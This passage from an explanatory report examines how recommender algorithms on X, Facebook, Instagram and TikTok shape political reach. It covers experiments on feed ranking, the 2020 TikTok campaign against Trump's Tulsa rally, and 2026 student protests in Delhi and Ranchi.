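Some participants, 784 at the start of the study and 599 at the end, also ran a browser extension that copied the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A language model then sorted the posts by political leaning and type of account.

| | Chronological feed | Recommender feed | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +27.4% |
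| Posts by news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% | −58.1% |
| Posts by entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +21.5% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% | +19.9% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% | +3.1% |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 | +480% |

The last column compares the two feeds of the same people, so it can differ from a simple comparison of the averages.

The two feeds differed even more in median likes than in average likes, which a few extremely popular posts pull up. The median post had 40 likes in the chronological feed and 933 in the recommender feed, where three-quarters of posts had at least 174. A tenants' group with 3,000 followers may never get 174 likes for a rally announcement. The recommender probably caused some of the gap itself, since showing a post to more people gives it more chances to collect likes.

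Liberal activists' share of posts rose from 12.9% to 16.1%, and conservative activists' from 8.4% to 11.0%. An organiser's own announcement might therefore do better on For You while a local newspaper's report of the same rally does worse. But Gauthier and colleagues classified accounts by type and did not count calls to action, so the extra activist posts may have been mostly commentary.

### How recommendations become followers

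The researchers also collected the public follow lists of 2,387 participants after the experiment.

| Feed before the study | Feed during the study | Participants who followed conservative accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 8.0% |
| Chronological | Recommender | 11.7% |
| Recommender | Recommender | 9.8% |
| Recommender | Chronological | 10.0% |

Switching from the chronological feed to the recommender made people 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account. The recommender also led people to follow more political activists, and conservative activists accounted for the entire increase.

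The recommender had also shown liberal activists more often, but Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in how many liberal accounts people followed. Democrats outnumbered Republicans in the sample by more than two to one, so many participants may already have followed the liberal activists they liked.

The new follows changed what people would see without the recommender. The browser extension had copied both feeds, so the researchers could compare the chronological feeds of people who had spent the summer on For You with those of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Conservative activists' share of posts was 6.1 percentage points higher in the For You group's chronological feeds. The two groups' chronological feeds had shown no such difference before the experiment.

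Gauthier and colleagues describe this as a 28% increase. For that to be correct, conservative activists must have supplied about 22% of the posts to begin with, far more than their 8.4% share of participants' chronological feeds overall. The percentage-point figure is therefore safer to use.

Recommendations can thus add to organic reach a few weeks later by bringing in followers. In the two-route model, the tenants' federation's march announcement got 10,000 direct views, and each view led to 0.3 more through reshares and 0.5 more through recommendation, for a total of 50,000. If a summer of recommendations brings in enough followers to raise the next announcement's direct views to 10,500, the total rises to 52,500 at the same rates.

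Suppose X stops recommending the federation's posts. The next announcement gets 10,500/0.7 = 15,000 views, compared with 14,286 if the federation had never gained those followers. X would attribute the additional 714 views to follows and reshares, although they exist only because of the summer's recommendations. Lum and Lazovich simulated this baseline problem, and it has now been observed among real users.

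Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, gave a similar interpretation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He thought the recommender had worked by amplifying engaging posts, after which users changed whom they followed, rather than by persuading people directly.

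### Why switching the recommender off did not undo its effects

People who moved from For You to the chronological feed did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. Few people are likely to unfollow an activist just because they changed a setting, so followers still see that activist's posts, newest first.

Political opinions followed the same pattern. People who switched to the recommender became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the recommender off changed neither opinion significantly, even though that experiment had three times as many participants. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

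Gauthier and colleagues argue that lasting follows help explain the difference. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, because nobody in the study used the recommender for seven weeks and then switched it off. The people who switched it off had been using it before the study began, some perhaps for years.

The starting groups also contained different kinds of people. For You was the default, so anyone on the chronological feed had chosen it. Those users were slightly older, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for news. The effects of switching the algorithm on and off still differed after the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics. But they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a wish to control one's own feed, and people who had deliberately avoided recommendations may react to them more strongly.

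The follow lists don't fit the explanation perfectly either. Among long-standing For You users, 9.8% followed conservative accounts, compared with 11.7% of people who had just switched to that feed. If recommendations simply added conservative follows over time, the long-standing users should have been the most likely to follow such accounts. The gap may mean little, because the two groups had originally chosen different feeds and the second had only about 270 people.

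If the explanation is right, a rule that forced X to offer everyone a chronological feed tomorrow would leave past recommendations partly in place.

### The 2020 study of Facebook and Instagram

Before the X experiment, the best-known test of this kind had only switched the recommender off. Andrew Guess and colleagues ran it with Meta around the 2020 US presidential election and published it in *Science* in 2023. From September 24 to December 23, Meta gave some participants a chronological feed and left the rest on their usual one. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an announcement from Guess's department.

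People on the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform each day than people on the usual feed. They spent 37% more time there than the average US user, while people on the usual feed spent 73% more, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*.

Political posts made up a 15.2% larger share of the chronological feed than of the recommender feed on Facebook, and a 4.8% larger share on Instagram. But if the number of posts people saw on Facebook fell in proportion to the time they spent there, to 79%, they saw about 9% fewer political posts on the chronological feed (0.79 × 1.152 ≈ 0.91). On X in 2023, political posts were more common in the recommender feed.

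Guess and colleagues expected the chronological feed to reduce political participation online and offline, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). The feed reduced likes, comments and reshares but had no detectable effect on voter turnout. Guess said there was "limited evidence" that the changes had affected people's political attitudes or their behaviour off the platform.

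A feed's effect on voter turnout is a poor guide to its effect on rally attendance. Hardly anyone in the United States needed Facebook to learn about the November 2020 election, but many people who would gladly go to a rally about rent never hear about it. A feed could therefore affect protest attendance a good deal without affecting voting.

As in Twitter's holdout, people on the chronological feed still saw posts from friends who were using the recommender. Guess and colleagues suggested that this might have hidden part of the effect, and that the three-month experiment might have been too short.

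In the first of two companion experiments, Meta removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. This cut political content by nearly 20% and political news by more than half, the University of Texas at Austin reports. These users knew less about the news as a result, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. Reshares were evidently a major route for political information on Facebook, even in a feed ranked by a recommender.

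In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid some users $150 to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. The comparison group left for only one week. The longer break reduced a combined measure of political participation, mainly because people took part in less political activity online. Its effect on turnout, which the researchers checked against state voting records, was close to zero.

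Allcott and colleagues say social media might affect protest attendance, but a change in one activity may not show up in a combined measure. Someone who leaves Facebook can also still hear about a march from a friend who uses it. The experiment therefore measures what one person loses by leaving, which could be much less than a movement would lose if Facebook disappeared.

These results are compatible with what happened on X. Participants on Facebook and Instagram had built up their friends, pages and followed accounts while the platforms were making recommendations, and they kept them when the ranking changed. Messing argued in a letter to *Science* that recommendations of friends, pages and groups may polarise the networks people form. No experiment has switched on Facebook's recommender for people who were not used to it, so nobody knows whether doing so would change whom they follow.

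### Meta changed its ranking during the study

Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with Facebook's normal ranking, but Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to that ranking around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) criticised the original paper for not reporting these changes.

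Guess and colleagues found that posts from untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. This may not show how well Facebook's recommender normally protects people from misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to track views of links to more than a thousand news sources. They found that the share of those views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower from election day until early March 2021 than in the surrounding months.

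If the entire 24% drop came from the emergency changes and applied throughout the experiment, undoing it would shrink the 40.9% gap to about 22% (1 − 0.591/0.76). That probably overcorrects, because election day came almost six weeks into the 13-week experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. However, Bagchi and colleagues point out that a surge in false claims after the election may have hidden part of the effect of Meta's changes.

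Guess and colleagues had partly answered this criticism in the original paper by acknowledging that a different ranking system might have produced different results. The project's organisers also stressed that Meta could reject a proposed study only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and could not block findings. Michael Wagner, the political communication researcher who monitored the project, thought Meta had shaped the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence, but called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, according to Iyer.

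These safeguards make it unlikely that Meta censored the results, but they do not address the complaint that readers were unknowingly comparing a chronological feed with an unusual version of the recommender. A later manuscript, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, repeats the charge that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. It is addressed to Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, who led another of the project's studies, and also objects to researchers' reliance on Meta's own categories and classifiers.

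Bagchi and colleagues did not examine participation, so their criticism doesn't overturn the finding on turnout. But it makes that finding harder to apply to an ordinary month, when Meta is not trying to calm its feeds. Meta still hasn't disclosed when it made most of the 63 changes, so no one outside the company can cleanly divide the experiment into periods before and after them.

### How far the X results apply to protests

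As Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge, X could also have changed its recommender without their knowledge during their seven-week experiment in 2023. X has since replaced its ranking model, so although the experiment shows that a recommender can change whom people follow, it cannot show which accounts For You helps today.

The estimates are also imprecise. The 3.7-point rise in following conservative accounts has a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 7.0 points. The interval for the extra posts by conservative activists in chronological feeds is 1.0 to 11.3 points, so the recommender may have added anywhere from one to eleven such posts per hundred. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the study. If about a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, the result depends on roughly 150 people's feeds.

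The opinion changes were modest, about 0.12 standard deviations on a measure combining all the policy and news questions, and seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. The participants were fairly active users in one country, and the effects are probably smaller for people who rarely open X. Ramón Salaverría, a journalism professor at the University of Navarra, told Science Media Centre Spain that a similar political shift in other countries was possible but so far only a hypothesis.

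Most importantly, Gauthier and colleagues did not measure whether anyone attended a protest. Detecting an effect on attendance would have required a much larger study. Suppose 3% of people on the chronological feed attend a protest in seven weeks, and the recommender raises that to 4%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 5,300 people on each feed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas the X experiment switched the recommender on for 580.

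Experiments can give a clearer answer when they change only the posts being studied. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Without needing X's cooperation, the researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved those posts up or down. This changed how participants felt about the other party.

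A similar browser extension could move announcements of local rallies up the feeds of a random half of the participants, and all participants would later report whether they went. However, the extension could not change what they saw in X's phone app, and word of mouth between the two halves would again make the feed's effect look smaller than it is.

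## The TikTok campaign against Trump's 2020 Tulsa rally

In June 2020, TikTok users urged one another to register for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and then stay home. They wanted to leave seats empty, whereas most calls to action try to draw a crowd. Registering required a phone number but no travel, so a teenager in Indianapolis could take part as fully as one in Tulsa. A recommender that finds sympathetic viewers all over the country is therefore much more useful for this kind of call than for the tenants' group's rent rally.

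The Trump campaign announced the event on Twitter on June 11. Fans of Korean pop (K-pop) soon began sharing the registration details and encouraging people to sign up without going, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Did TikTokers and K-pop fans foil Trump's Tulsa rally?* (2020). Also on June 11, Mary Jo Laupp, a 51-year-old grandmother in Iowa, posted a TikTok video suggesting that people book free tickets to leave seats empty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Did TikTok teens and K-pop fans punk Trump's comeback rally?* (2020). She had about 1,000 followers at the time, according to Audacy's *K-Pop Fans, TikTok Teens, Grandmother Claim Torpedoing Turnout at Trump Rally*.

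Laupp's earlier videos had a few thousand views at most. The Daily Dot's *Grandma's TikTok challenge leads thousands to register for Trump rally in protest* reports that this one had 1.8 million several days before the rally. It had more than 2 million the day after the rally, so most of those views came while people could still act on it.

On June 15 Trump's campaign manager, Brad Parscale, announced more than a million ticket requests. The Tulsa Fire Department counted fewer than 6,200 people at the June 20 rally, in an arena with about 19,000 seats. The count covers tickets scanned by about 7:30 p.m. and leaves out journalists, campaign staff and people in box suites, according to The Hill's *Tulsa Fire Department says Trump rally attendance was about 6,200*. A campaign official told The Hill that 12,000 people had gone through the metal detectors, which would still have left about 7,000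 seats empty.

### Did the prank keep anyone out?

The Anchorage Daily News thought the prank had almost certainly inflated the campaign's expectations to some degree, but had probably not caused the low turnout. The entry rules support that view, because false registrations did not take anyone's seat. *TikTok Prank May Account For Trump Rally's Low Attendance Rate* (Allyn, 2020), published by NPR, reported that the campaign set no cap on registrations. Parscale said that entry was first come, first served and that registration was not required. He had an obvious reason to play down the prank, but The Daily Dot had reported before the rally that some people were pointing out that registration was unnecessary.

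The TikTok campaign could still have reduced attendance indirectly. Tim Fullerton, who had worked on Barack Obama's presidential campaign, suggested that the apparent interest probably led Trump's staff to do less to bring people in. Yashar Ali, a journalist who used to run large rallies, argued that boasting about ticket requests discourages people from coming, according to The Week's *4 reasons Trump's big comeback rally in Tulsa was two-thirds empty*. City officials expected at least 100,000 people downtown, and a supporter who heard that might well have decided not to drive a long way just to stand outside. Nobody appears to have measured either effect.

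No one outside the campaign knows how many of the million requests were false. Parscale said his staff had removed tens of thousands of bogus phone numbers. If each number stood for one request, at least 900,000 requests remained, and the fire department counted fewer than one scanned ticket for every hundred of them. Many of the remaining requests may have been pranks that the staff missed, since people could sign up with temporary numbers. But the campaign had also emailed the invitation to its entire list, according to Fullerton. Many real supporters may have clicked without planning to travel to Oklahoma, so the number of requests would have been a poor forecast of the crowd even without TikTok.

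The rally also took place during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. About half of Republicans were at least somewhat worried that they or a relative would catch the virus, according to a June poll in the Associated Press' *Trump rally size raises question about risk in age of virus* (2020). Campaign staff noticed few older people or families with young children in the arena and attributed this to fear of the virus and of violence. The campaign also said that protesters had blocked supporters from reaching the metal detectors, although people at the scene described largely peaceful protests (Michigan Public, 2020). None of these accounts estimates how many people each cause kept away.

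### The calls compared with the same users' other videos

The false registrations may have fooled the campaign without reducing attendance, but the videos reached a large audience. In *#TulsaFlop*, Jack Bandy and Nicholas Diakopoulos studied how much TikTok's recommender contributed to that reach. They began with seven videos that a journalist had compiled, then collected every video they could find that used the same soundtracks or hashtags and was published by the day of the rally. This gave them 619 calls to action by 616 users. For comparison, they also downloaded up to 500 recent videos by each user, bringing the dataset to 80,682 videos, including the calls to action.

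Comparing each person's call to action with their other videos was sensible, because a famous comedian's call would get more plays than a schoolgirl's however the recommender treated videos about Tulsa. The median call got 292 plays, compared with 155 for the other videos. About 30% of the calls got more than 1,000 plays, twice the proportion of the other videos.

For 76% of users, the call to action got more plays than their median video. If the calls had been ordinary videos, about half would have beaten that median. The median gain was only 90 plays, but the average was 9,606 because a few calls gained far more than the rest. One user with fewer than 20,000 followers got over 2 million plays on a call, while none of that user's other videos had passed 100,000.

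The 616 users gained an average of 9,606 plays, or about 5.9 million in total, and that one video supplied roughly a third of them. The typical participant gained almost nothing from posting a call. The campaign still benefited from having so many participants, because each new video was another chance of a hit and nobody could have predicted which one it would be.

However, the researchers found the calls through soundtracks and hashtags that other people were also using, whereas many of the users' other videos, which served as the baseline, presumably did not join any trend. Some of the gain may therefore have come from joining a popular challenge, which might have helped a dance video too. Comparing the calls with the same users' videos in non-political challenges would have helped separate the effect of the political content from that of joining a challenge.

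### Likes, followers and plays

Bandy and Diakopoulos also ranked all the videos by plays and compared that ranking with rankings on other measures. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean that videos with more plays had no overall tendency to rank higher or lower on the other measure.

| Measure | Rank correlation with plays |
|---|---|
| Likes | 0.86 |
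| Comments | 0.58 |
| Shares | 0.52 |
| Author's followers | 0.48 |

They took this as evidence that each video gains its audience through a loop of engagement and recommendation rather than through follower relationships. That fits TikTok's account of its recommender. But likes would also track plays closely on a chronological feed with no recommender. If one viewer in ten likes whatever appears, a post with 10,000 views gets about 1,000 likes and a post with 100 views gets about ten.

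The follower figure is also hard to interpret. All of a user's videos share one follower count in the data, so the count cannot explain why one video got 50 plays and another 50,000. The researchers also took the counts after the rally, when some accounts had already grown because of the calls, so those accounts' follower counts are partly a result of their views. Laupp, for example, told The Daily Dot that her following had tripled overnight.

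Another TikTok study gave follower counts much more importance. *Slapping Cats, Bopping Heads, and Oreo Shakes* (2021) compared the most- and least-liked videos from hashtag searches and found that the creator's follower count was the most reliable indicator of a hit. Creators with more than 10,000 followers were more likely than others to have a hit. This need not contradict the Tulsa result, since large accounts may have hits more often while the success of any particular video still depends on how viewers react to it.

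Viewing records are better evidence than either set of public counts. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) used records donated by TikTok users to distinguish videos by accounts they followed from videos by accounts they didn't. The videos by unfollowed accounts were significantly more popular across TikTok, and participants were more likely to watch them to the end. This supports the idea that TikTok's biggest videos are watched well beyond the author's followers, but the study did not trace the Tulsa calls to action.

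### A regression that found no separate boost

The calls to action got more plays, but they also got more likes, comments and shares. To test whether they got more plays than their engagement would predict, Bandy and Diakopoulos fitted a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary widely. The model predicted a video's plays from its length, likes, comments, shares, its author's follower count, and whether it was a Tulsa call to action.

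Tulsa calls had 0.6% more predicted plays than other videos with the same values on every other variable (a ratio of 1.00633), or about six more for a video with 1,000 plays. The difference was not statistically significant. Bandy and Diakopoulos concluded that higher engagement, rather than any systematic amplification of the calls, explained the additional plays.

There are other reasons to treat the model with caution. It predicts slightly fewer plays for videos with more shares, the opposite of what TikTok's description would suggest. The researchers warned that likes, comments and shares rise together, so the model cannot show how much each contributes. The model also uses a plain count of likes, and each like multiplies predicted plays by 1.00012. With everything else held constant, 1,000 additional likes raise the prediction by about 13%, but 100,000 multiply it by around 160,000.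 The negative figure for shares would offset some of this in practice, but the model may well fit the most-played videos badly, and those supplied most of the campaign's audience.

### Why controlling for likes can hide a boost

The larger problem is that likes are both a cause and a result of views. When viewers like a video, TikTok shows it to more people, who add more likes. If TikTok had favoured the Tulsa calls from the start, their like counts would have risen along with their views, so holding likes constant would remove part of the effect the researchers were looking for.

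Suppose ordinary videos get one like for every ten views, and a call would have had 1,000 views without special treatment. TikTok secretly doubles that to 2,000. A simple comparison that controls for likes sets the call beside ordinary videos with the same number of likes, and its answer depends on how the viewers reacted:

| Viewers' reaction to the boosted call | Views | Likes | Views of ordinary videos with as many likes | Apparent effect |
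|---|---|---|---|---|
| They like it at the usual rate | 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 | None |
| They like it twice as often as usual | 2,000 | 400 | 4,000 | A 50% penalty |
| They like it half as often as usual | 2,000 | 100 | 1,000 | A 100% boost |

The true boost is the same in every row. The comparison finds it correctly only when the additional views bring no additional likes.

Statisticians call a variable like this a bad control. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises that adjusting for anything the treatment may have changed is almost always a bad idea, because it removes the part of the effect that passes through that variable. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) notes that such an adjustment can also create a false association. The table shows an apparent penalty because a call can get 400 likes by having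 either many viewers or unusually keen ones.

The Tulsa viewers were probably enthusiastic. On average, the calls to action received 2,274 more likes and 9,606 more plays than users' median videos, or about one additional like for every four additional plays. Some creators also asked viewers to like and comment "for the algorithm". The study does not report how often viewers liked the same users' ordinary videos. If that rate was lower, the regression could have understated a real boost.

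Leaving engagement out would not solve the problem. The calls' median was 88% higher than the other videos', but that difference includes the effects of interest in the prank, sharing by K-pop fans on Twitter and the popularity of a soundtrack. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026), which examines studies that compare changes over time between groups, finds that including a bad control and dropping it are both hard to justify. A better test for the Tulsa calls would have compared how the first few hundred viewers reacted to each video with how many people TikTok showed it to next, but outsiders did not have that data.

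The null result is still evidence against one kind of favouritism. If TikTok staff had "heated" the campaign's videos by pushing all the calls to many uninterested people, plays would have risen without a matching rise in likes, as in the last row of the table. The regression shows no sign of this. A heavy penalty on the calls as a group, beyond what their engagement would predict, also looks unlikely. The study gives no margin of error for the 0.6% figure, so it is hard to say how large a boost or penalty it excludes.

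Special treatment of two or three videos might also not show up in an average across hundreds. The researchers left videos with no plays or no engagement out of the model, so their analysis would not have included a call that TikTok had hidden from almost everyone.

TikTok's recommender may have supplied most of the calls' audience even if it gave them no special treatment. The regression tested whether TikTok treated the calls differently from other videos with similar engagement, but it did not estimate how many people would have seen them without recommendations. If all 20,000 followers of the most successful account had watched its call ten times, they would have produced 200,000 plays, a tenth of the total. The For You feed is the most likely source of the rest.

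### What the play counts leave out

Bandy and Diakopoulos considered their reliance on play counts the study's most important limitation. A play count does not show whether someone found a video through For You, the author's profile or the Discover tab, which listed trends. TikTok probably also counts each loop of a short video as a new play, and it rounded any figure above 1,000.

The researchers collected the figures more than a week after the rally, after news coverage had sent more people to the videos. Their sample was not random and probably missed parts of the campaign. One participant told The New York Times that many of those involved had deleted their posts, according to Vice's *TikTokers, K-pop stans claiming major victory against Trump*. If people with large followings were the most likely to delete their posts, the surviving videos would understate how much followers mattered.

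None of the data shows whether people who viewed the videos went on to register. Many of the 20,000 comments on Laupp's video came from people who said they had signed up, but they could have been joking. At least one creator withdrew a call to register, worried that signing up would boost Trump's ego and give personal data to the campaign. Parscale had already called the sign-ups the "biggest data haul" of all time.

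Later researchers have studied political TikTok on a much larger scale. *Fifteen Seconds of Fame* (2022) identified 11,546 accounts that posted mainly about politics and analysed nearly 2 million of their videos. But no later study appears to have established where the Tulsa calls got their views, and it may be too late to find out how TikTok worked that June. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that audits of TikTok's algorithm are hard to reproduce and that their findings soon go out of date. Control of the app in the United States also changed in January 2026, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

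## Instagram and the 2026 student protests in Delhi and Ranchi

One very large Instagram account backed the student protests in Delhi in the summer of 2026, whereas the Tulsa prank had spread through hundreds of mostly small accounts. The account belonged to the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), a parody party with more followers than any real party in India. When students in Ranchi, the capital of Jharkhand state, clashed with police that August, their protest seemed to get far less attention on Instagram. Politicians from the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) blamed Meta for the difference, while the CJP accused Meta of blocking posts about the Delhi protest.

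### From a parody account to a sit-in

On May 15, 2026, India's chief justice, Surya Kant, compared some unemployed young people and activists to cockroaches during a court hearing. Abhijeet Dipke, a political communications strategist studying at Boston University, founded the CJP in response, and its social media accounts opened the next day. *Indian Gen Zers turn online parody account into political movement* (Saaliq, 2026) reports that five days later its Instagram page had more than 15 million followers, compared with 8.8 million for the BJP. The page had 22 million within a week of opening, according to Nieman Reports' *Student Uprisings in India Short-Circuit an Outdated Media Machine* (2026), and 26.5 million by early August.

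A new account has no followers to see its first posts, so the CJP's early audience must have come from other people's shares, searches, news coverage and recommendations. Instagram helps new accounts by testing videos early on people who don't follow them. Recommendations therefore probably brought in many of the CJP's first followers, but nobody appears to have published the number. By July those people counted as the CJP's own following, much as the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment kept following accounts they had found through For You.

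Following a joke account takes one tap, but more than 350,000 people, about 1.6% of the account's 22 million followers, also filled in a form to join the party.

The CJP then took up a leak of exam papers for NEET, the national entrance test for medical colleges, and demanded the resignation of the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan. Protesters held a 36-day sit-in at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central Delhi, and set out for Parliament on July 20. Police used tear gas and batons. Tens of thousands of students protested in the streets of Delhi, according to Michigan Public. Pradhan resigned and the protest ended on July 25, according to Open Magazine's *Parliamentary Panel to Meet Tech Giants on Platform Regulation* (2026).

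The Indian fact-checking site Alt News calls Instagram one of the movement's "principal engines", because volunteers and creators used it to spread protest calls and coordinate demonstrations. This is good evidence that organisers relied on the app, but it doesn't show how many people marched because of a post. If 50,000 people marched, that was roughly one marcher for every 500 followers. Most followers presumably lived too far away to come or followed only for the jokes.

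### NDTV's comparison

On August 12, two days after the police clash in Ranchi, the broadcaster NDTV (2026) compared the two protests on Instagram using data from the analytics firm DataBeings. The first three rows of the table show the reported figures, and the other rows are derived from them.

| | Delhi | Ranchi | Delhi divided by Ranchi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 5,239 | 1,062 | 4.9 |
| Accounts that posted | 3,100 | 290 | 10.7 |
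| People reached | 18 million | 600,000 | 30 |
| Reach per post | 3,436 | 565 | 6.1 |
| Reach per account | 5,806 | 2,069 | 2.8 |

The thirtyfold gap in reach can be split in two ways. Delhi had 4.9 times as many posts as Ranchi and 6.1 times the reach per post, or 10.7 times as many accounts and 2.8 times the reach per account. The per-account gap is smaller because the Ranchi accounts posted more often, 3.7 times each compared with 1.7 for Delhi. Neither split measures the recommender's effect, because people decide whether to post, and a post's reach combines follows, shares and recommendations.

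Posts about the Delhi protest reached about 3.8% of Instagram's 480 million users in India, and posts about the Ranchi protest reached about 0.1%. NDTV also divided the number of Delhi posts, 5,239, by the number of users, got 0.001%, and presented this as a puzzle because the protest had seemed to be everywhere. That percentage is a much less useful measure of visibility, since most people on Instagram watch far more than they post and a single video can reach millions.

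Even the reach figures are doubtful. NDTV reported over 3,500 engagements per Delhi post, slightly more than the average reach. That would mean about one reaction for every person reached, although most people scroll past most posts without reacting. Reach may be an estimate, or "engagement" may include plays, but NDTV did not explain how DataBeings measured reach or engagement.

The search terms are another problem. DataBeings searched for "Delhi CJP Protest" and then "Ranchi CJP Protest". Someone filming the Ranchi clash might well have written "Jharkhand students" without mentioning the CJP, and the search could have missed that video.

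NDTV's figures for views per reel suggest that the keyword search missed some widely viewed reels. Reels about Jharkhand peaked at an average of 280,000 views early in the protest. Three reels at that average would have 840,000 views, but the combined reach of all 1,062 Ranchi posts in the keyword search was only 600,000. Both figures could be correct because views include repeat plays, but the reel averages probably come from a different and much more popular set of videos. The true gap could be much smaller than thirtyfold.

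### Other explanations for the gap

The CJP had over 20 million followers before the march, and NDTV named no comparable account behind the Ranchi protest. All the Delhi posts together reached 18 million people, fewer than the CJP's following. It is very unlikely, but possible, that everyone reached was already a CJP follower, so the total alone cannot show that Instagram pushed the protest to people who did not follow the CJP.

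In the two-route model, two protests can differ widely in total reach even if the recommender treats them identically, so the totals alone reveal little about the recommender's effect. Suppose, for simplicity, that reach means views and that both protests have the same rates as the tenants' federation's march, 0.3 for resharing (*r*) and 0.5 for recommendation (*a*). If the Delhi posts began with 3.6 million direct views and the Ranchi posts with 120,000, the totals would be 18 million and 600,000.

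If both sets of posts had begun with 120,000 direct views, and *a* was 0.5 for Ranchi and 0.693 for Delhi, the totals would be 600,000 and about 17 million. The recommender would account for almost the whole gap, but this would not prove favouritism, because Instagram's predictions depend on how people react. Viewers may have been keener to watch and share videos of a hunger strike and a march on Parliament.

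Large creators also helped the Delhi protest much more than the Jharkhand one. At the Delhi protest's peak, one in three reels posted by the top 100 accounts was about Jantar Mantar, while the share about Jharkhand never rose above 3%. The creators chose what to film, although some may have chosen Delhi because they saw that videos about it were doing well. Their reels brought in their own followers in addition to the CJP's.

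News coverage may also have made the Delhi protest more visible on Instagram. The protest took place in the national capital, lasted for weeks and ended with a cabinet minister's resignation. Prime Minister Narendra Modi responded with selfie videos, which also made the news. Organiser's *Why did Instagram amplify Jantar Mantar but not Ranchi?* (2026) names user behaviour, content quality and mainstream media attention as possible influences alongside the algorithm. Organiser is a weekly close to the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, the Hindu nationalist organisation from which the BJP grew, so it had no obvious reason to defend Meta.

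The timing of views also differed. Views per Delhi reel rose from the clashes on July 20 to a peak of 300,000 on the day Pradhan resigned. Views per Jharkhand reel started almost as high but had fallen sharply by the time of the clash in Ranchi on August 10. This pattern does not fit well with the claim that Instagram limited the Jharkhand protest's reach from the beginning. Instagram could have imposed a limit later, but viewers could also have tired of student protests after watching them through July. Videos of the Ranchi clash also had little time to collect views, because NDTV published its analysis only two days afterward.

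### Claims that Meta boosted Delhi and muted Ranchi

Nishikant Dubey, the BJP politician who chairs Parliament's committee on information technology, accused Meta of favouring the CJP after the committee questioned the company on August 3. He told reporters that the "algorithm" for four established parties was only 23 million, while a group he did not name had 27 million.

These figures look like follower counts. NDTV's *Parliament IT Panel Chief Highlights Rise Of Some Groups, Points To Algorithm* gives May follower counts for three of those parties: 8.7 million for the BJP, 13.2 million for Congress and 1.9 million for the Aam Aadmi Party, a total of 23.8 million. The CJP had 26.5 million in August. *Algorithms under scanner* (Singh, 2026) describes the same numbers as people "reached". The following day, Hindustan Times' *'CJP got 30 million views, BJP only 10 mn'* (2026) reported that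 Dubey had cited view totals as evidence of promotion. Neither follower counts nor view totals show how people came to see a post.

Dubey also claimed that platforms favour new accounts, citing a forum opposed to India's system of reserved places in education and public jobs, which had gained 7 million followers in under a week. The claim has some basis, since Instagram made changes in 2024 that favoured smaller creators. But favouring new accounts does not in itself favour one political side, and it should also have helped any new accounts set up for the Ranchi protest.

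Organiser's *How CJP protest content flooded Instagram feeds* (2026) reported complaints from people who saw CJP posts without following such accounts or taking much interest in politics. This may well have happened, but it would show only that the recommender was working, not that Meta had given it special instructions. Showing favouritism would require evidence that CJP videos reached more non-followers than other videos that viewers liked equally well.

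After NDTV's comparison, the BJP leader Amit Malviya wrote on X that Meta was "guilty of suppressing the Jharkhand student protest" while boosting the one in Delhi. His question about how Meta chooses what to promote is fair, but he treated the gap in visibility as proof of its cause, and the comparison doesn't show why the gap exists.

An allegation of payment has even less evidence behind it. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, asked Meta whether it had accepted money to promote content that could cause public disorder, according to government sources in The New Indian Express's *Centre turns up heat on Meta* (2026). Organiser then ran the headline *Meta admits it was paid to boost 'certain types of content'* (2026). Singh (2026), in *Meta acknowledges gaps in algorithms during talks with Indian Govt*, gives a milder version, in which Meta's executives reportedly said that heavy spending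 to promote some kinds of content had sometimes caused problems. Meta sells advertising, so it is routinely paid to promote content, and neither account identifies the CJP as a buyer.

### Hidden posts and blocked accounts

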